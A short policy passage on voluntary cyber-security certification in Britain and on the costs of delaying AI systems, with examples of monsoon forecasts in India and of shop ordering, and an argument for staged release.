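Voluntary schemes cost less, but their results are hard to judge. British organisations with the government's Cyber Essentials certificate are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance, according to parliamentary debates recorded in Westminster Brief. Part of the gap may arise because careful organisations are more likely to get certified.

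Delaying a useful system can also do harm. If regulators had required a year's trial before India sent out its AI monsoon forecasts, farmers would have gone without them during the long pause in the 2025 rains. Shops that wait a year for AI ordering throw away food they could have sold. Staged release avoids much of this harm, because the first districts or shops benefit from the system while they test it for the others.
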